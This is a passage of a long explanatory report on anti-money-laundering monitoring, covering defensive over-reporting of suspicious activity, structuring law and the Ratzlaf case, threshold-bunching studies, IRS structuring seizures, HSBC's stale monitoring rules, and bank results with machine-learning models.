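Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering, the bank's signal is correct 90% of the time, a report costs $50 and the government exposes 1% of unreported laundering. By Bayes' rule, a transaction with a low signal then has a 0.11% probability (*β*) of being laundering. If the fine is $1 million, not reporting that transaction costs the bank about $11 on average, less than the $50 report, so the bank does not report it. If the fine exceeds about $4.5 million, not reporting costs more than $50 on average, and the bank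 does best to report everything.

A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $5 per transaction, a fine below about $116,000 does not make monitoring worthwhile for the bank. Between the two limits, the bank monitors and reports only the high signals, which is what the government wants.

When a bank reports every transaction, the government cannot tell which ones looked suspicious. Under these assumptions, a government that allocates its effort as well as it can will expose about 67% of laundering if the bank reports selectively, but about 9% if the bank reports everything, the same as with no reports. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions therefore first increase and then fall back. Takáts calls this an "information Laffer curve", after the idea that very high tax rates bring in less revenue.

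The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because a government that fears greater harm investigates more, and a bank that misses a report is then already more likely to be fined. Takáts proposes lower fines, temporary exemptions from fines for banks with good reporting records, and a fee for each report. The fee would charge the bank for some of the harm each extra report does by diluting the others, and the government could return the revenue to the industry.

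Much of this depends on the assumption in step 3. Real SARs contain a narrative in which a bank can explain why it is worried or make clear that it is not. Investigators could recover some of the lost information by reading the narratives, though reading millions of them takes time.

### Evidence for and against the model

In US data, Takáts found the pattern that the model predicts. The number of SARs that banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed each year grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Penalties rose steeply over the period. Yet federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. FinCEN warned in 2005 that banks were coming to believe that the way to avoid trouble with regulators was to file more reports, whether or not the activity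 was suspicious.

These trends fit the model but do not prove it. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks. FinCEN's own fines for unfiled SARs began only in 2002, after prosecutions had started to fall, although other penalties had risen earlier. Takáts also counted only cases where laundering was the most serious charge, which would exclude a case where a SAR helped convict a drug dealer of trafficking.

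Bankers have described the same incentive. Baer (2017) told Congress on the banking industry's behalf that compliance officers had powerful reasons to trigger as many alerts and file as many SARs as possible, because "defensive" reports protect the bank if a customer later turns out to be a criminal. Bankers know these incentives first-hand, but they also benefit if Congress believes penalties are too high.

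The best evidence against the model comes from Italy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority. It compares changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks, which removes trends common to all banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authority took some action afterwards. The increase was not confined to low-quality reports, so pressure from supervisors does not always produce noise.

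But Takáts's model also predicts that more pressure improves reporting up to a point. The Italian banks may have been below that point and the American ones above it. An inspection is also a milder threat than a fine of tens of millions of dollars.

Over-reporting is likely to damage the search for new suspects much more than work on known ones. In the model, investigators use reports to choose whom to investigate, and every needless report makes that choice harder. But an investigator who already has a suspect can search the database for the name, and reports on other people do not get in the way. The IRS figures are consistent with this difference, but they would look similar if reports had always been poor at revealing new crimes.

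FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to have supervisors focus on serious failures would move US policy partly in the direction Takáts recommends. Banks would have less reason to file reports merely to protect themselves, but they might also monitor less if the expected penalty fell too far. In October, while the rule was still a proposal, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

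## How did launderers adapt to fixed thresholds?

Banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, so launderers split their cash into smaller sums and spread it over several days, banks and people. A different threshold would not have stopped them, because people can stay below any figure they know. Congress instead made it a crime to split cash to avoid the report. The offence therefore depends on why a customer chose an amount, and payment records do not show that.

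### From an amount to a purpose

The 1970 act let the Treasury set the reporting threshold, and in 1972 it chose $10,000. GAO notes that the Treasury has never adjusted the figure for inflation, although $10,000 then had the buying power of more than $70,000 today. Only the bank had a duty to report. If a customer bought a $9,000 cheque at each of two banks, neither bank had to file a report, and it was unclear whether the customer had broken any law.

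Prosecutors tried to fill the gap with a general law against concealing facts from the government. In a 1983 case, the defendant had turned about $185,200 in cash into about 21 cashier's cheques (cheques drawn on the bank's own funds), each for less than $10,000 and some under false names. The appeals court accepted the charge. Other appeals courts rejected similar charges, some because customers had no legal duty not to split their cash. Congress settled the disagreement in 1986 by making structuring a separate offence.

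The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) recount this history, including an illustration from the Senate committee behind the 1986 law. Someone who turns $18,000 into two $9,000 cheques commits the offence if they do it to keep the banks from reporting it, but not if they do it for any other reason.

Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Reno casino in 1988 and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. It provided a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks. Knowing that banks also had to report large cash sales, he bought $76,000 worth of cheques, each for $9,500 and each from a different bank.

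Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the cash to avoid the reports. But the law punished only people who violated it "willfully", and the court held, five to four, that the government also had to prove he knew that splitting was illegal. The majority did not think structuring was always sinister. A business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear burglars or want to hide money from a former spouse. The dissenters objected that prosecutors would seldom be able to prove such knowledge, and that the decision reopened the loophole Congress had tried to close.

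Congress responded by removing the word "willfully" from the offence. According to TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, the government must now prove that a person split transactions, knew that banks report cash above $10,000, and intended to evade that report. It need not prove that the person knew splitting was illegal or that the cash came from crime.

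In 1970 the test was the amount of cash, which a cashier could count. Since 1986 the law has also considered the person's purpose, and the dispute over Ratzlaf concerned only how much the person must know about the law. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) reminded banks that they must file SARs on suspected structuring even when no currency transaction report is due, so a bank has to infer purpose from a pattern of deposits.

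Banks still report structuring very often, four decades after the ban. According to Berkovic's *What is Structuring in Banking?*, a software vendor's guide that cites FinCEN's annual review, about a quarter of SARs from fiscal 2025 mentioned it (1.25 million of 4.8 million). The figure counts suspicions rather than crimes, and it is probably high partly because deposits just under $10,000 are easy for a rule to detect.

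### Measuring the response to a threshold

If people keep their transactions below a threshold, there will be more transactions just under it than there would otherwise be. Economists call this bunching. They measure it by comparing the actual number of transactions of each size with an estimate of how many there would have been without the threshold. They usually make that estimate by fitting a smooth curve to the counts for amounts further from the threshold.

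*How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice?* (Nershi, 2020) applied the method to cryptocurrency exchanges, which publish the size of each trade. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, had asked its members to make exchanges check customers' identities for transactions of 1,000 dollars or euros and above, and countries had agreed to do so by July 2020. Nershi collected 34 days of trades from the start of that month and analysed 23 exchanges in eight countries. The table gives the estimated excess of trades in the 100 dollars or euros below the threshold, as a multiple of the number predicted.

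| Location of the exchanges | Bitcoin | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| China | 20.6 | |
| Japan | 16.6 | 15.5 |
| St Kitts and Nevis | 11.0 | |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| British Virgin Islands | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Estonia | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Singapore | | 1.3 |
| United States | −0.2 (not significant) | 0.2 (not significant) |

People also like round numbers, which could produce a cluster even if no one was avoiding the check. Nershi tested for this by repeating the analysis at 700 and 1,300, where no check applied, and mostly found no clusters. The British exchange Extstock provides even better evidence. It checked identities at 1,000 euros, even when it paid customers in dollars. Sales of Ethereum for dollars clustered around $1,115, just below the equivalent of 1,000 euros. Exchanges of Ethereum for Bitcoin, which required no check, did not cluster, so the customers selling for dollars were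 evidently responding to the rule.

The figures for individual countries are less certain. China's comes from a single exchange. The US estimate for Bitcoin is weak evidence that Americans did not adapt, because it is so imprecise that the true value could be about 6, which would be more than Britain's. Bunching also does not prove laundering, because cryptocurrency attracts many people who value privacy for its own sake, though Nershi argues that few honest people would go to such trouble to avoid a single identity check.

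The task force had also asked exchanges to look for risky customers below the threshold. Nershi expected them to neglect this vaguer duty, because a regulator can easily verify that an exchange checks identities at 1,000 euros but not that it uses good judgement. The heavy bunching fits that expectation. The published version, *How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025), again concludes that customers adjust the size of their transactions to avoid the check.

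### New thresholds for cash purchases of property

A new reporting threshold in the US property market seems to have produced hardly any reaction. Until 2016, someone could buy a US home through a company, without a mortgage, and no party to the sale had to tell the authorities who owned the company. In January of that year, FinCEN announced temporary orders requiring title insurers, which protect buyers against defects in ownership, to identify the people behind companies that bought homes this way for more than $1 million in Miami-Dade or $3 million in Manhattan. By late 2018, FinCEN had extended the orders to 22 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000 in all of them.

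Two groups of economists studied the results using Zillow's property sales data and reached opposite conclusions. Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala wrote in ProMarket (2018) that the weekly value of companies' all-cash purchases fell by 66% after the first orders took effect, a drop of $45 billion a year in their sample. They found no clear sign that buyers had switched to trusts, cheaper homes or neighbouring counties, but cash purchases by buyers other than companies rose. Rantala told the Miami Herald that they were not claiming the money had left the market.

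Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, found that the orders had almost no effect on the number of all-cash purchases by companies. They used 22 million sales from 2015 to 2019 to compare counties under an order with similar counties that did not yet have one. The estimated change was about −4%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −18% to +12%. All-cash company purchases fell in Miami and Manhattan after the first order, but so did purchases by individuals with mortgages, which the order did not cover.

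Collin and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a mistake in identifying which buyers were companies. Their explanation is persuasive because the fall in company purchases that Hundtofte and Rantala found also appeared in counties that had no order. Hundtofte and Rantala suspected that buyers everywhere feared further regulation. But if some companies began to appear as individuals in the data, company purchases would seem to fall across the country and other cash purchases would seem to rise, which is what Hundtofte and Rantala observed.

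Collin and colleagues also examined prices around five of the thresholds, from $300,000 to $3 million, and found no bunching of sales just below any of them. In New York City, where a 1% tax on home sales starts at $1 million, the same data show clear bunching just under that price. So buyers and sellers do adjust prices when crossing a threshold costs them money, and the data are good enough to detect this.

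The most likely reason for the lack of reaction is that the orders did not frighten anyone. When Collin and colleagues wrote, the authorities had not publicly linked any property seizure or criminal investigation to the orders, and some title insurers may have complied only in part. Another possible reason is that too few purchases were criminal for a change to show in the totals, though the researchers consider this less likely.

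A reporting rule can be useful even if people don't try to avoid it, because it may record purchases that investigators want to see. FinCEN said that 37% of the transactions reported under the orders by mid-2019 involved someone who was also the subject of a suspicious activity report (SAR). Collin and colleagues caution that banks may simply file SARs on the same kind of large company payment, whether or not a crime is involved.

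### Where the money goes instead

Bunching studies can detect only people who keep their transactions close to the threshold. People who move their money elsewhere leave no cluster, so a threshold can appear to work well at one bank while the laundering continues at another.

Ratzlaf's cheques show why a bank cannot detect this alone. He bought eight cheques of $9,500 each, $76,000 in total, from eight different banks. The cash-deposit rule worked through earlier requires four deposits and $30,000 at a single bank, so a similar rule for cheques would not have flagged him anywhere. According to the dissent, he and his wife tried to buy two cheques at some banks. Those banks could add up the cash from both purchases and told the couple that the bank would have to file a report, and the couple cancelled.

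The authorities would also have struggled to piece the sum together. The Treasury receives reports from every bank, but a $9,500 sale creates no currency transaction report, so it could have done so only if several banks had separately become suspicious and filed SARs. The casino received the whole $76,000, but in cheques, which it did not have to report. The offence can span many banks, as FFIEC notes, but each bank monitors only its own accounts.

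Splitting cash among people creates the same difficulty. Jensen and colleagues describe networks of "smurfs", low-level helpers who each move a small part of the money, sometimes without knowing it is criminal. A few weeks after his tour of the banks, Ratzlaf gave cash to three other people to buy cheques for him. Launderers have to pay helpers, who may talk, so a threshold can make laundering more expensive and riskier even when it doesn't expose it.

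Launderers also move between channels. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a study of ten years of SARs, reports that structuring increased significantly in spring 2020, when the pandemic closed many cash-heavy businesses. It attributes the increase to criminals who had been mixing their money with the takings of such businesses and had to split their deposits when those businesses closed. If so, much of the laundering had previously passed through deposits that looked like ordinary trade. But honest businesses also took in less cash that spring, and some that used to deposit more than $10,000 at a time may have dropped just below that amount and attracted suspicion.

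Using deposit machines, as launderers did at Australia's Commonwealth Bank, also avoids cashiers who might become curious about a customer.

The evidence that launderers switched to exchanges in other countries is less direct. In Nershi's data, bunching varied widely between countries, which would give launderers a reason to choose exchanges where nobody looks closely at trades below the threshold. But the data do not follow individual customers, so they cannot show that anyone switched.

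### Public and secret thresholds

The $10,000 threshold is public, and Ratzlaf learned of it from the casino. Banks keep their own alert thresholds confidential, hoping that launderers cannot stay below a figure they don't know.

Jensen and colleagues tested whether this works at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 customers, where one of the three researchers worked. They examined two types of transaction from 2019, with about 50,000 and 250,000 records, for too many amounts just below the secret threshold and too few above it. They found no sign of either. The bank later abolished one of the thresholds, which should have changed the amounts if customers had been avoiding it. The researchers compared the last month under that threshold with the same period a year later and found no significant difference.

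This is encouraging, but the test can miss a small number of well-informed launderers. The researchers measured its sensitivity by adding artificial structuring to simulated data. When they split 0.5% of the transactions, the test detected it in both data sets. When they split 0.1%, the test found nothing in the smaller set, where that share was about 50 large transactions in a year. The test also assumes that launderers who know a threshold will stay close to it, since each extra transaction costs money and adds risk. It would miss those who stay far below the threshold out of caution.

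This caution is itself a benefit of secrecy. A launderer who doesn't know the threshold has to leave a wide margin, and so needs more transactions or more helpers to move the same amount. Each extra transaction or helper is another chance for a cashier to notice something or for a different rule to trigger an alert.

Secret thresholds tend to leak because the engineers who enter them and the analysts who review their alerts have to know them and can pass them on. Jensen and colleagues cite several cases in which bank employees helped criminals launder money, and warn that confidential thresholds can give "a false sense of security". FinCEN had a similar experience with property. Collin and colleagues cite press and industry reports that it sent title insurers a confidential order in April 2018 lowering the threshold to $300,000. In August, three months before FinCEN published the new terms,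 Hundtofte and Rantala were already writing about an unannounced expansion.

Customers can also infer what attracts a bank's attention when it questions a deposit or closes an account. The ban on disclosing SARs slows this learning. Some secret thresholds are easy to guess from public ones, because a bank that wants to find people avoiding a $10,000 report has to look at sums somewhat below $10,000.

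People who know the threshold may not understand how the bank applies it. TIGTA examined documents from 235 structuring investigations and found that in 37% of them the bank had filed currency transaction reports on some of the split cash. The customers had kept each transaction small, but the bank had added up those made on the same day. The customers generally did not know about the reports. Keeping people from learning how the bank adds up transactions may therefore protect its monitoring even after everyone knows the threshold.

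### The cost to people with lawful money

The Supreme Court's imaginary business owner was typical of the people whose money the IRS later seized. Under civil forfeiture, the US government can take property without convicting its owner of a crime. TIGTA reviewed a random sample of 301 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main ground for such a seizure. In 252 of the 278 cases where it could establish the money's background (91%), it found no evidence that the money came from crime or served any illegal activity other than structuring. Most of the owners were businesses that handle cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

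The IRS found tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. Only one of the 252 owners pursued her case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

Investigators justified seizures mainly by the pattern of transactions. In 89% of the 235 investigations with usable documents, they listed sums between $9,000 and $10,000. They interviewed the owner before the seizure in only six investigations. Of the 229 interviews that TIGTA could examine, 210 took place after the seizure, so the judge who approved the warrant usually had no explanation to consider. In 54 interviews, the owner gave a reason that TIGTA considered plausible, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash the business could hold. TIGTA found no evidence that the IRS had considered 43 of these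 explanations.

In 141 of the 229 interviews, however, the owners said they knew about the reporting form and had deliberately stayed below $10,000, which the law forbids. The pattern of deposits was therefore a fairly good sign of structuring but a poor sign of the crimes that the law was meant to expose. Some of these admissions deserve caution, because the agents had told only five of the 229 people about their right to remain silent.

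The 91% figure doesn't measure how many people who structure cash are honest, because the audit covered only seizures that rested mainly on structuring. It would have left out drug cases in which investigators relied on other laws. A file with no evidence of a crime also doesn't prove that the money was clean, especially when investigators had little reason to look further. TIGTA found that some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures followed by a negotiated settlement. Police forces and other agencies that took part could receive a share of the proceeds. By September 2015 the Treasury had approved $25.3 million for them, out of $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases since fiscal 2012.

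In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with such seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 the next year. From June 2016 the IRS sent about 1,860 letters telling owners how to ask for their money back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit. TIGTA urged the IRS to return the $17.1 million without waiting for the owners to apply. The IRS disputed that figure and said the law does not require the money in a structuring case to come from crime.

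## Why do rule sets grow stale, and has machine learning helped?

A launderer who learns of a threshold can change the next deposit to avoid it. Banks change their rules much more slowly, mostly by adding new ones. Rules for old products stay in force as others accumulate, until the set is too large to test properly. Figures published by banks suggest that machine learning has helped, but the banks produced most of these figures themselves, and the models are trained largely on cases that earlier rules and analysts selected.

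### Why banks add rules and seldom remove them

A bank has a reason to add a rule each time the police describe a new laundering method or an examiner finds a gap. Removing even a useless rule is harder to defend, because if a launderer later uses the method the rule covered, an examiner can trace the failure to the manager who approved the removal.

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, describes a related habit called "no SAR left behind" in its 2024 *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*. When a bank changes its monitoring, it tries to make sure the new version still catches every case it has reported in the past. Under that test, a rule that has produced 5,000 alerts and one report has to stay, even if the bank filed that report only to protect itself. The group's members want lighter supervision, so they have an interest in describing current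 supervision as wasteful, but their account fits the incentives that Part 504's annual sign-off creates in New York.

Review procedures also slow changes. According to the Wolfsberg Group's *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (2025), model validators, compliance staff and auditors often examine the same monitoring model from similar angles, each with their own process and sometimes with contradictory recommendations. Covering a new risk then takes months instead of weeks. Reviewers also spend time re-examining the reasons for old parameters when a bank wants only a small adjustment.

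### How the gaps open

Suppose a bank uses the cash-deposit rule from the earlier example and then launches an instant-payment app. Money that arrives through the app is not a cash deposit, so it cannot trigger the rule, whatever the amount. As prices rise, more honest shops make cash deposits that reach the rule's $7,000 minimum, and false alerts increase. If the bank suppresses alerts on shops it has already cleared, someone has to keep that condition up to date too.

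Overlapping rules can also create a gap if one team loosens a rule because a second rule covers the same behaviour, and another team later loosens the second rule because it is relying on the first.

### HSBC's monitoring from 2010 to 2018

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, found several of these problems at HSBC. In December 2021 it fined HSBC Bank plc £63.9 million for serious weaknesses in its transaction monitoring between March 2010 and March 2018. The bank's automated systems checked hundreds of millions of transactions a month. HSBC did not dispute the findings and settled early, which reduced the fine from £91.4 million.

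The first weakness was in the scenarios. Until 2014 HSBC did not consider whether they covered the relevant risks. Mishcon de Reya's *FCA fines HSBC £63.9m for deficient transaction monitoring controls*, a law firm's summary of the case, lists activity that the systems did not adequately flag:

- activity that did not match what the bank expected when the customer opened the account;
- money from high-risk countries that arrived by any route other than a wire transfer;
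- repeated transactions in round amounts;
- structuring without cash, such as writing several cheques to disguise one large payment;
- changes in a customer's activity over time.

HSBC also failed to test and update its thresholds before 2016, and failed to test the ones it introduced afterwards. Some were set at levels that made it almost impossible for the scenario to find anything. The bank had too many thresholds to test whether they were appropriate, yet it had too few scenarios, so the size of a rule set is a poor guide to how much it covers.

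HSBC also failed to check whether the data entering its monitoring systems was complete and accurate, though outside advisers had long recommended it. It kept no list of its correspondent relationships, in which it handles payments for other banks and knows little about their customers. As a result, some of those banks' payments never reached the monitoring systems, so better thresholds would not have caught them.

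The FCA gave two examples of customers HSBC missed. One was a construction company director who belonged to a tax fraud conspiracy that set up a string of fake companies. The bank failed to spot 16 suspicious deposits into his account in one day. The other was a cigarette smuggler who had to pay £1.2 million to the tax authority. While the smuggler was in prison, unusual activity continued on the account from July 2014 to March 2017 without triggering an alert.

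These examples do not show how much laundering HSBC missed overall, and some of its thresholds may have been wrong from the start rather than out of date. But the bank had ample warning. In 2012 the US Department of Justice found that its American subsidiary had failed to monitor wire transactions from Mexico, partly because of its monitoring systems. US authorities later found a similar failure to update scenarios at TD Bank.

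Most of the remedies are routine. O'Connor's article in the trade journal Compliance Monitor, *"Serious weaknesses" in transaction monitoring cost HSBC £63.9m penalty*, recommends documenting the reason for each threshold, reviewing thresholds and suppression rules every year, and regularly comparing the monitoring data with the transaction records. HSBC itself pointed to new technology, telling The National (2021) that it had invested in systems that "go beyond the traditional approach to transaction monitoring".

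### How much of a rule set is redundant?

Banks keep their anti-money-laundering rules confidential, so the best measurements come from related fields. Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020), in *ARMS*, studied the payment-fraud rules of two online merchants. All five researchers worked for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software. One merchant's rule set grew from 77 to 90 rules in seven months. The other merchant had more than 190 rules and changed none of them during the study.

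The researchers wrote a program that switched rules off in different combinations and replayed old transactions to see what each combination would have missed. At the merchant with the unchanged set, it could remove about half of the rules and still catch at least 95% of the fraud that the full set caught. At the other merchant, it could remove about 80% without wrongly flagging more honest customers. Switching off about 58% of the rules at random, and keeping the best of 10,000 such attempts, worked about as well at the second merchant as a more elaborate search.

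The program had to test rules in combination because they affect each other. When several rules match a transaction, the one with the highest priority determines the outcome, so switching it off lets a lower-priority rule apply. Some rules also add a card or email address to a blacklist that other rules use. Removing a rule that looks useless on its own can therefore change the effect of other rules.

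The results come only from past data. The first merchant's results were also uncertain because its system had automatically declined about 14 times as many transactions as there were confirmed frauds, and nobody had checked most of the declined ones. The researchers therefore excluded that merchant's rules for declining payments from the pruning.

A bank would find it harder to prune laundering rules in this way, because it has no complaints from victims to show what the rules missed. It can identify duplicate rules but cannot easily tell whether a rule that never fires is useless or targets a rare crime.

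Rule sets can contain many redundant rules. *A Tree-based Approach for Detecting Redundant Business Rules* (2017) examined rules that check the valuation of investment funds. Eight of the 47 rules in one set overlapped with others, as did 73 of the 145 in another.

### Errors in firewall rules

Firewalls decide which traffic may enter or leave a computer network, and their rules also accumulate over years. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, looked for 12 well-known mistakes in 37 companies' firewalls. Nine of the mistakes appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Wool measured a firewall's complexity by adding up its rules, the network addresses and groups they referred to, and the possible paths between its connections. Only very simple firewalls had three mistakes or fewer.

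The study also shows how old rules can remain in use after the software improves. A newer version of the product had safer default settings that could have prevented five of the mistakes, but the average number of mistakes fell only from 9.6 to 7.2. According to Wool, this is probably because companies that upgraded an existing firewall kept their insecure rules.

Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the exercise with 84 firewalls from two manufacturers, 36 types of mistake and a revised measure of complexity. The number of mistakes roughly followed

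mistakes ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

A firewall with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 14 types of mistake, and one with a complexity of 10,000 about 22. This time newer software made no difference.

Neither sample was random. The companies had wanted their firewalls audited, perhaps because they suspected trouble, and Wool co-founded the firm that sells the auditing software. Part of the relationship also comes from the way Wool counted mistakes. A type of mistake counted if even one rule made it, so a longer list had more chances to contain each type. But an attacker needs only one bad rule to get in, so this does not make long lists safer.

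An extra firewall rule that permits traffic can let in connections that should be blocked. But most rules in a bank's monitoring system only create alerts, so too many of them mainly waste analysts' time. The exceptions are whitelists and other rules that suppress or close alerts, where a mistake lets suspicious activity pass unreviewed.

### What banks report about machine learning

Most machine-learning systems for monitoring are supervised, meaning they learn from past cases labelled suspicious or innocent. The bank then reviews the customers the model scores highest.

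The best-known results come from HSBC. Google Cloud's *Anti Money Laundering AI*, the product page for a monitoring system, advertises nearly two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity and over 60% fewer false positives, and attributes both figures to HSBC's own measurements. It omits the number of alerts, the period and what counted as confirmed, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

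Even if the figures are right, most alerts could still be false. Suppose that 95 of every 100 alerts were false under the old rules. Cutting false alerts by 60% would leave 38, and finding two to four times as many true ones would raise those from 5 to between 10 and 20. The share of false alerts would fall from 95% to between 66% and 79%. That would still be a large improvement, since there would be fewer alerts to review and more of them would find suspicious activity.

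*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, describes a model that looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. It uses 280 measurements, such as the ratio of incoming to outgoing money and how the last week's activity compares with that of the last 180 days. Each week it scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases, of which analysts can investigate about 100.

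In a month of live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the model's alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. That works out to about 269 confirmed mules instead of 129, and 33 false alerts instead of 82. The bank found roughly twice as many mules with 60% fewer false alerts, which is close to the lower end of what HSBC reported.

But this was one month at one bank, and the bank's own staff measured the results. Money mules are also easier for a model to learn to detect than most launderers, because fraud victims complain and the police send the bank seizure orders. The old rules were already far more accurate than ordinary laundering rules, whose alerts usually lead to a report less than 10% of the time.

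*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review, cites a 2020 study of DNB, a Norwegian bank, where a model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. If those figures are right, fewer reviews meant missing a fifth of the suspicious cases that the bank already knew about.

### Independent tests

Researchers outside the banks usually have to use invented data because real payment records are private. One advantage is that they know which accounts are criminal.

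The largest recent test is *Project Hertha*, which the BIS Innovation Hub, a research body for central banks, ran with the Bank of England and published in 2025. They simulated 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million transactions. Banks and payment firms tried to find the illicit accounts, with and without help from a system with data on payments across the whole network. Finextra's *Bank of England tests AI to spot real time payment fraud* reports that they found 12% more illicit accounts with that help.

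This gain is modest beside HSBC's figures, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Hertha tested what a network-wide view adds to the banks' own monitoring, not whether a model beats one bank's rules. Such a view could help catch launderers who spread their money over many banks, as Ratzlaf did with his cheques. National Technology News' *Bank of England uses AI to spot payment fraud* reports that the Bank called the technique "just one piece of the puzzle" and stressed the need for labelled examples to train on.

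*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) shows that most of a model's alerts can be correct even when it misses most of the laundering. On synthetic data, the best single model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct and only 11% were false alarms. Yet it scored 0.047 out of 1 on a measure that averages its accuracy over all the laundering in the test, which implies that the 64 correct alerts covered only a few per cent of the laundering. The study includes a warning that its numbers do not carry over to real payment platforms.

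### Models learn from what the rules caught

In the earlier example, the bank reported 450 of its 1,000 laundering transactions, along with 150 honest ones. If it trains a model on its records, the other 550 laundering transactions will be labeled innocent.

A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would find the same 450 laundering transactions and repeat the same 150 mistakes. It would score perfectly when tested against the bank's records, despite missing 55% of the laundering. In practice, a model may do better than its labels, because it may give high scores to any missed transactions that closely resemble reported ones. It is least likely to find laundering that looks unlike anything the bank has reported.

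OCBC's method shows how such errors can enter the training data. The bank had 1,680 known mules but only 496 customers whom analysts had cleared, so it added unlabelled customers as further examples of innocent customers. Some of these may have been undetected mules, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The model also uses links to customers the bank has already reported, so it is probably better at finding more members of known networks than at finding new networks.

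Other evidence can correct part of this. The Wolfsberg Group advises banks to train models on cases that staff found by hand and on requests from the police, as well as on past SARs. OCBC similarly used police seizure orders. Banks can also use unsupervised models, which need no labels and look for unusual activity. But as *JevRisk* points out, a common unsupervised method measures how unusual the activity is, not whether it suits the customer, so the model could flag a lawful business for being the only one of its kind.

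Blocking suspicious payments can make the training data worse. If a system declines a payment and nobody checks it, the bank never learns whether it was criminal. Aparício and colleagues warn that training on such payments creates a feedback loop in which the system learns to repeat its own decisions.

### When software closes the alerts

Automated triage is risky for the same reason. In April 2026 the OCC, a US bank regulator, issued an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York. The bank processes payments for fintech companies, including Wise and Crypto.com, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*. Its payment business had grown considerably since 2020.

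The OCC's *Consent Order* found that the bank had not adequately adjusted its alert thresholds to this growth. An automated triage system then closed "a very high percentage" of the alerts that did arise. Flaws in the system's logic, data and methodology led it to close alerts that it should have passed on for review. The bank's internal auditor failed to identify weaknesses in the wider anti-money-laundering programme. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

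The order does not give the percentage or describe the technology, so the system may have used machine learning, fixed rules or both. Most alerts are false, so closing most of them is not wrong in itself, but it is hard to check that the right ones were closed.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, 500 of which should be reported, and its software closes 9,000. If 2% of the closed alerts are suspicious, the bank misses 180 of the 500 it should report. An auditor who samples 100 closed alerts would have a 13% chance of finding none of them. To be confident of finding the problem, the auditor needs a larger sample and reviewers who don't simply accept the software's decisions.

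The OCC ordered the bank to hire an independent consultant to search for suspicious activity that the bank had failed to report. The search was possible because monitoring leaves records, but a late report cannot recover money that has already moved.

### Why most banks keep their rules

Machine learning models have spread without replacing the rules. Canada's BMO, for instance, advertised for someone to build monitoring with machine learning (*Data Scientist II, Anti Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring*, 2026). But *JevRisk* reported in November 2026 that most banks still run rule-based scenarios.

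Rules suit some tasks better than machine learning does. The Wolfsberg Group recommends rules for well-defined risks and for reporting duties that a bank can automate, supervised models where past investigations provide clear examples, and unsupervised models for unknown risks. A bank can write a rule as soon as the police describe a new laundering method, whereas a supervised model needs examples of it first.

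Rules are easier to explain too. OCBC had to add a language model to turn the scores into written reasons, because analysts found the raw charts slow to interpret. In a test on 20 alerts, the best of three language models scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The models' common errors included exaggerating a factor's contribution, occasionally tenfold. The mule model itself was influenced most by the customer's age and was more likely to flag older people, which a bank would probably hesitate to write down as a rule.

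Banks can combine the two approaches by using machine learning to write the rules. Martins, Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *RIFF*, extracted short rules from decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The extracted rules often detected fraud as well as the original trees, and they outperformed rules that experts had tuned by hand. An auditor can still read these rules, but they would reproduce any errors in the labels.

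In payment fraud, many systems run a model first and apply rules to its score to decide whether to accept, decline or review a transaction. Adding a model this way does not shrink the rule set. The Wolfsberg Group says that new monitoring should not merely add to the old, and that banks should accept missing some cases they would once have reported. Unless supervisors also accept this, a bank that buys a model must still maintain its old rules. It must also keep retraining the model to prevent it from deteriorating.

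## What do enforcement actions show about how monitoring fails?

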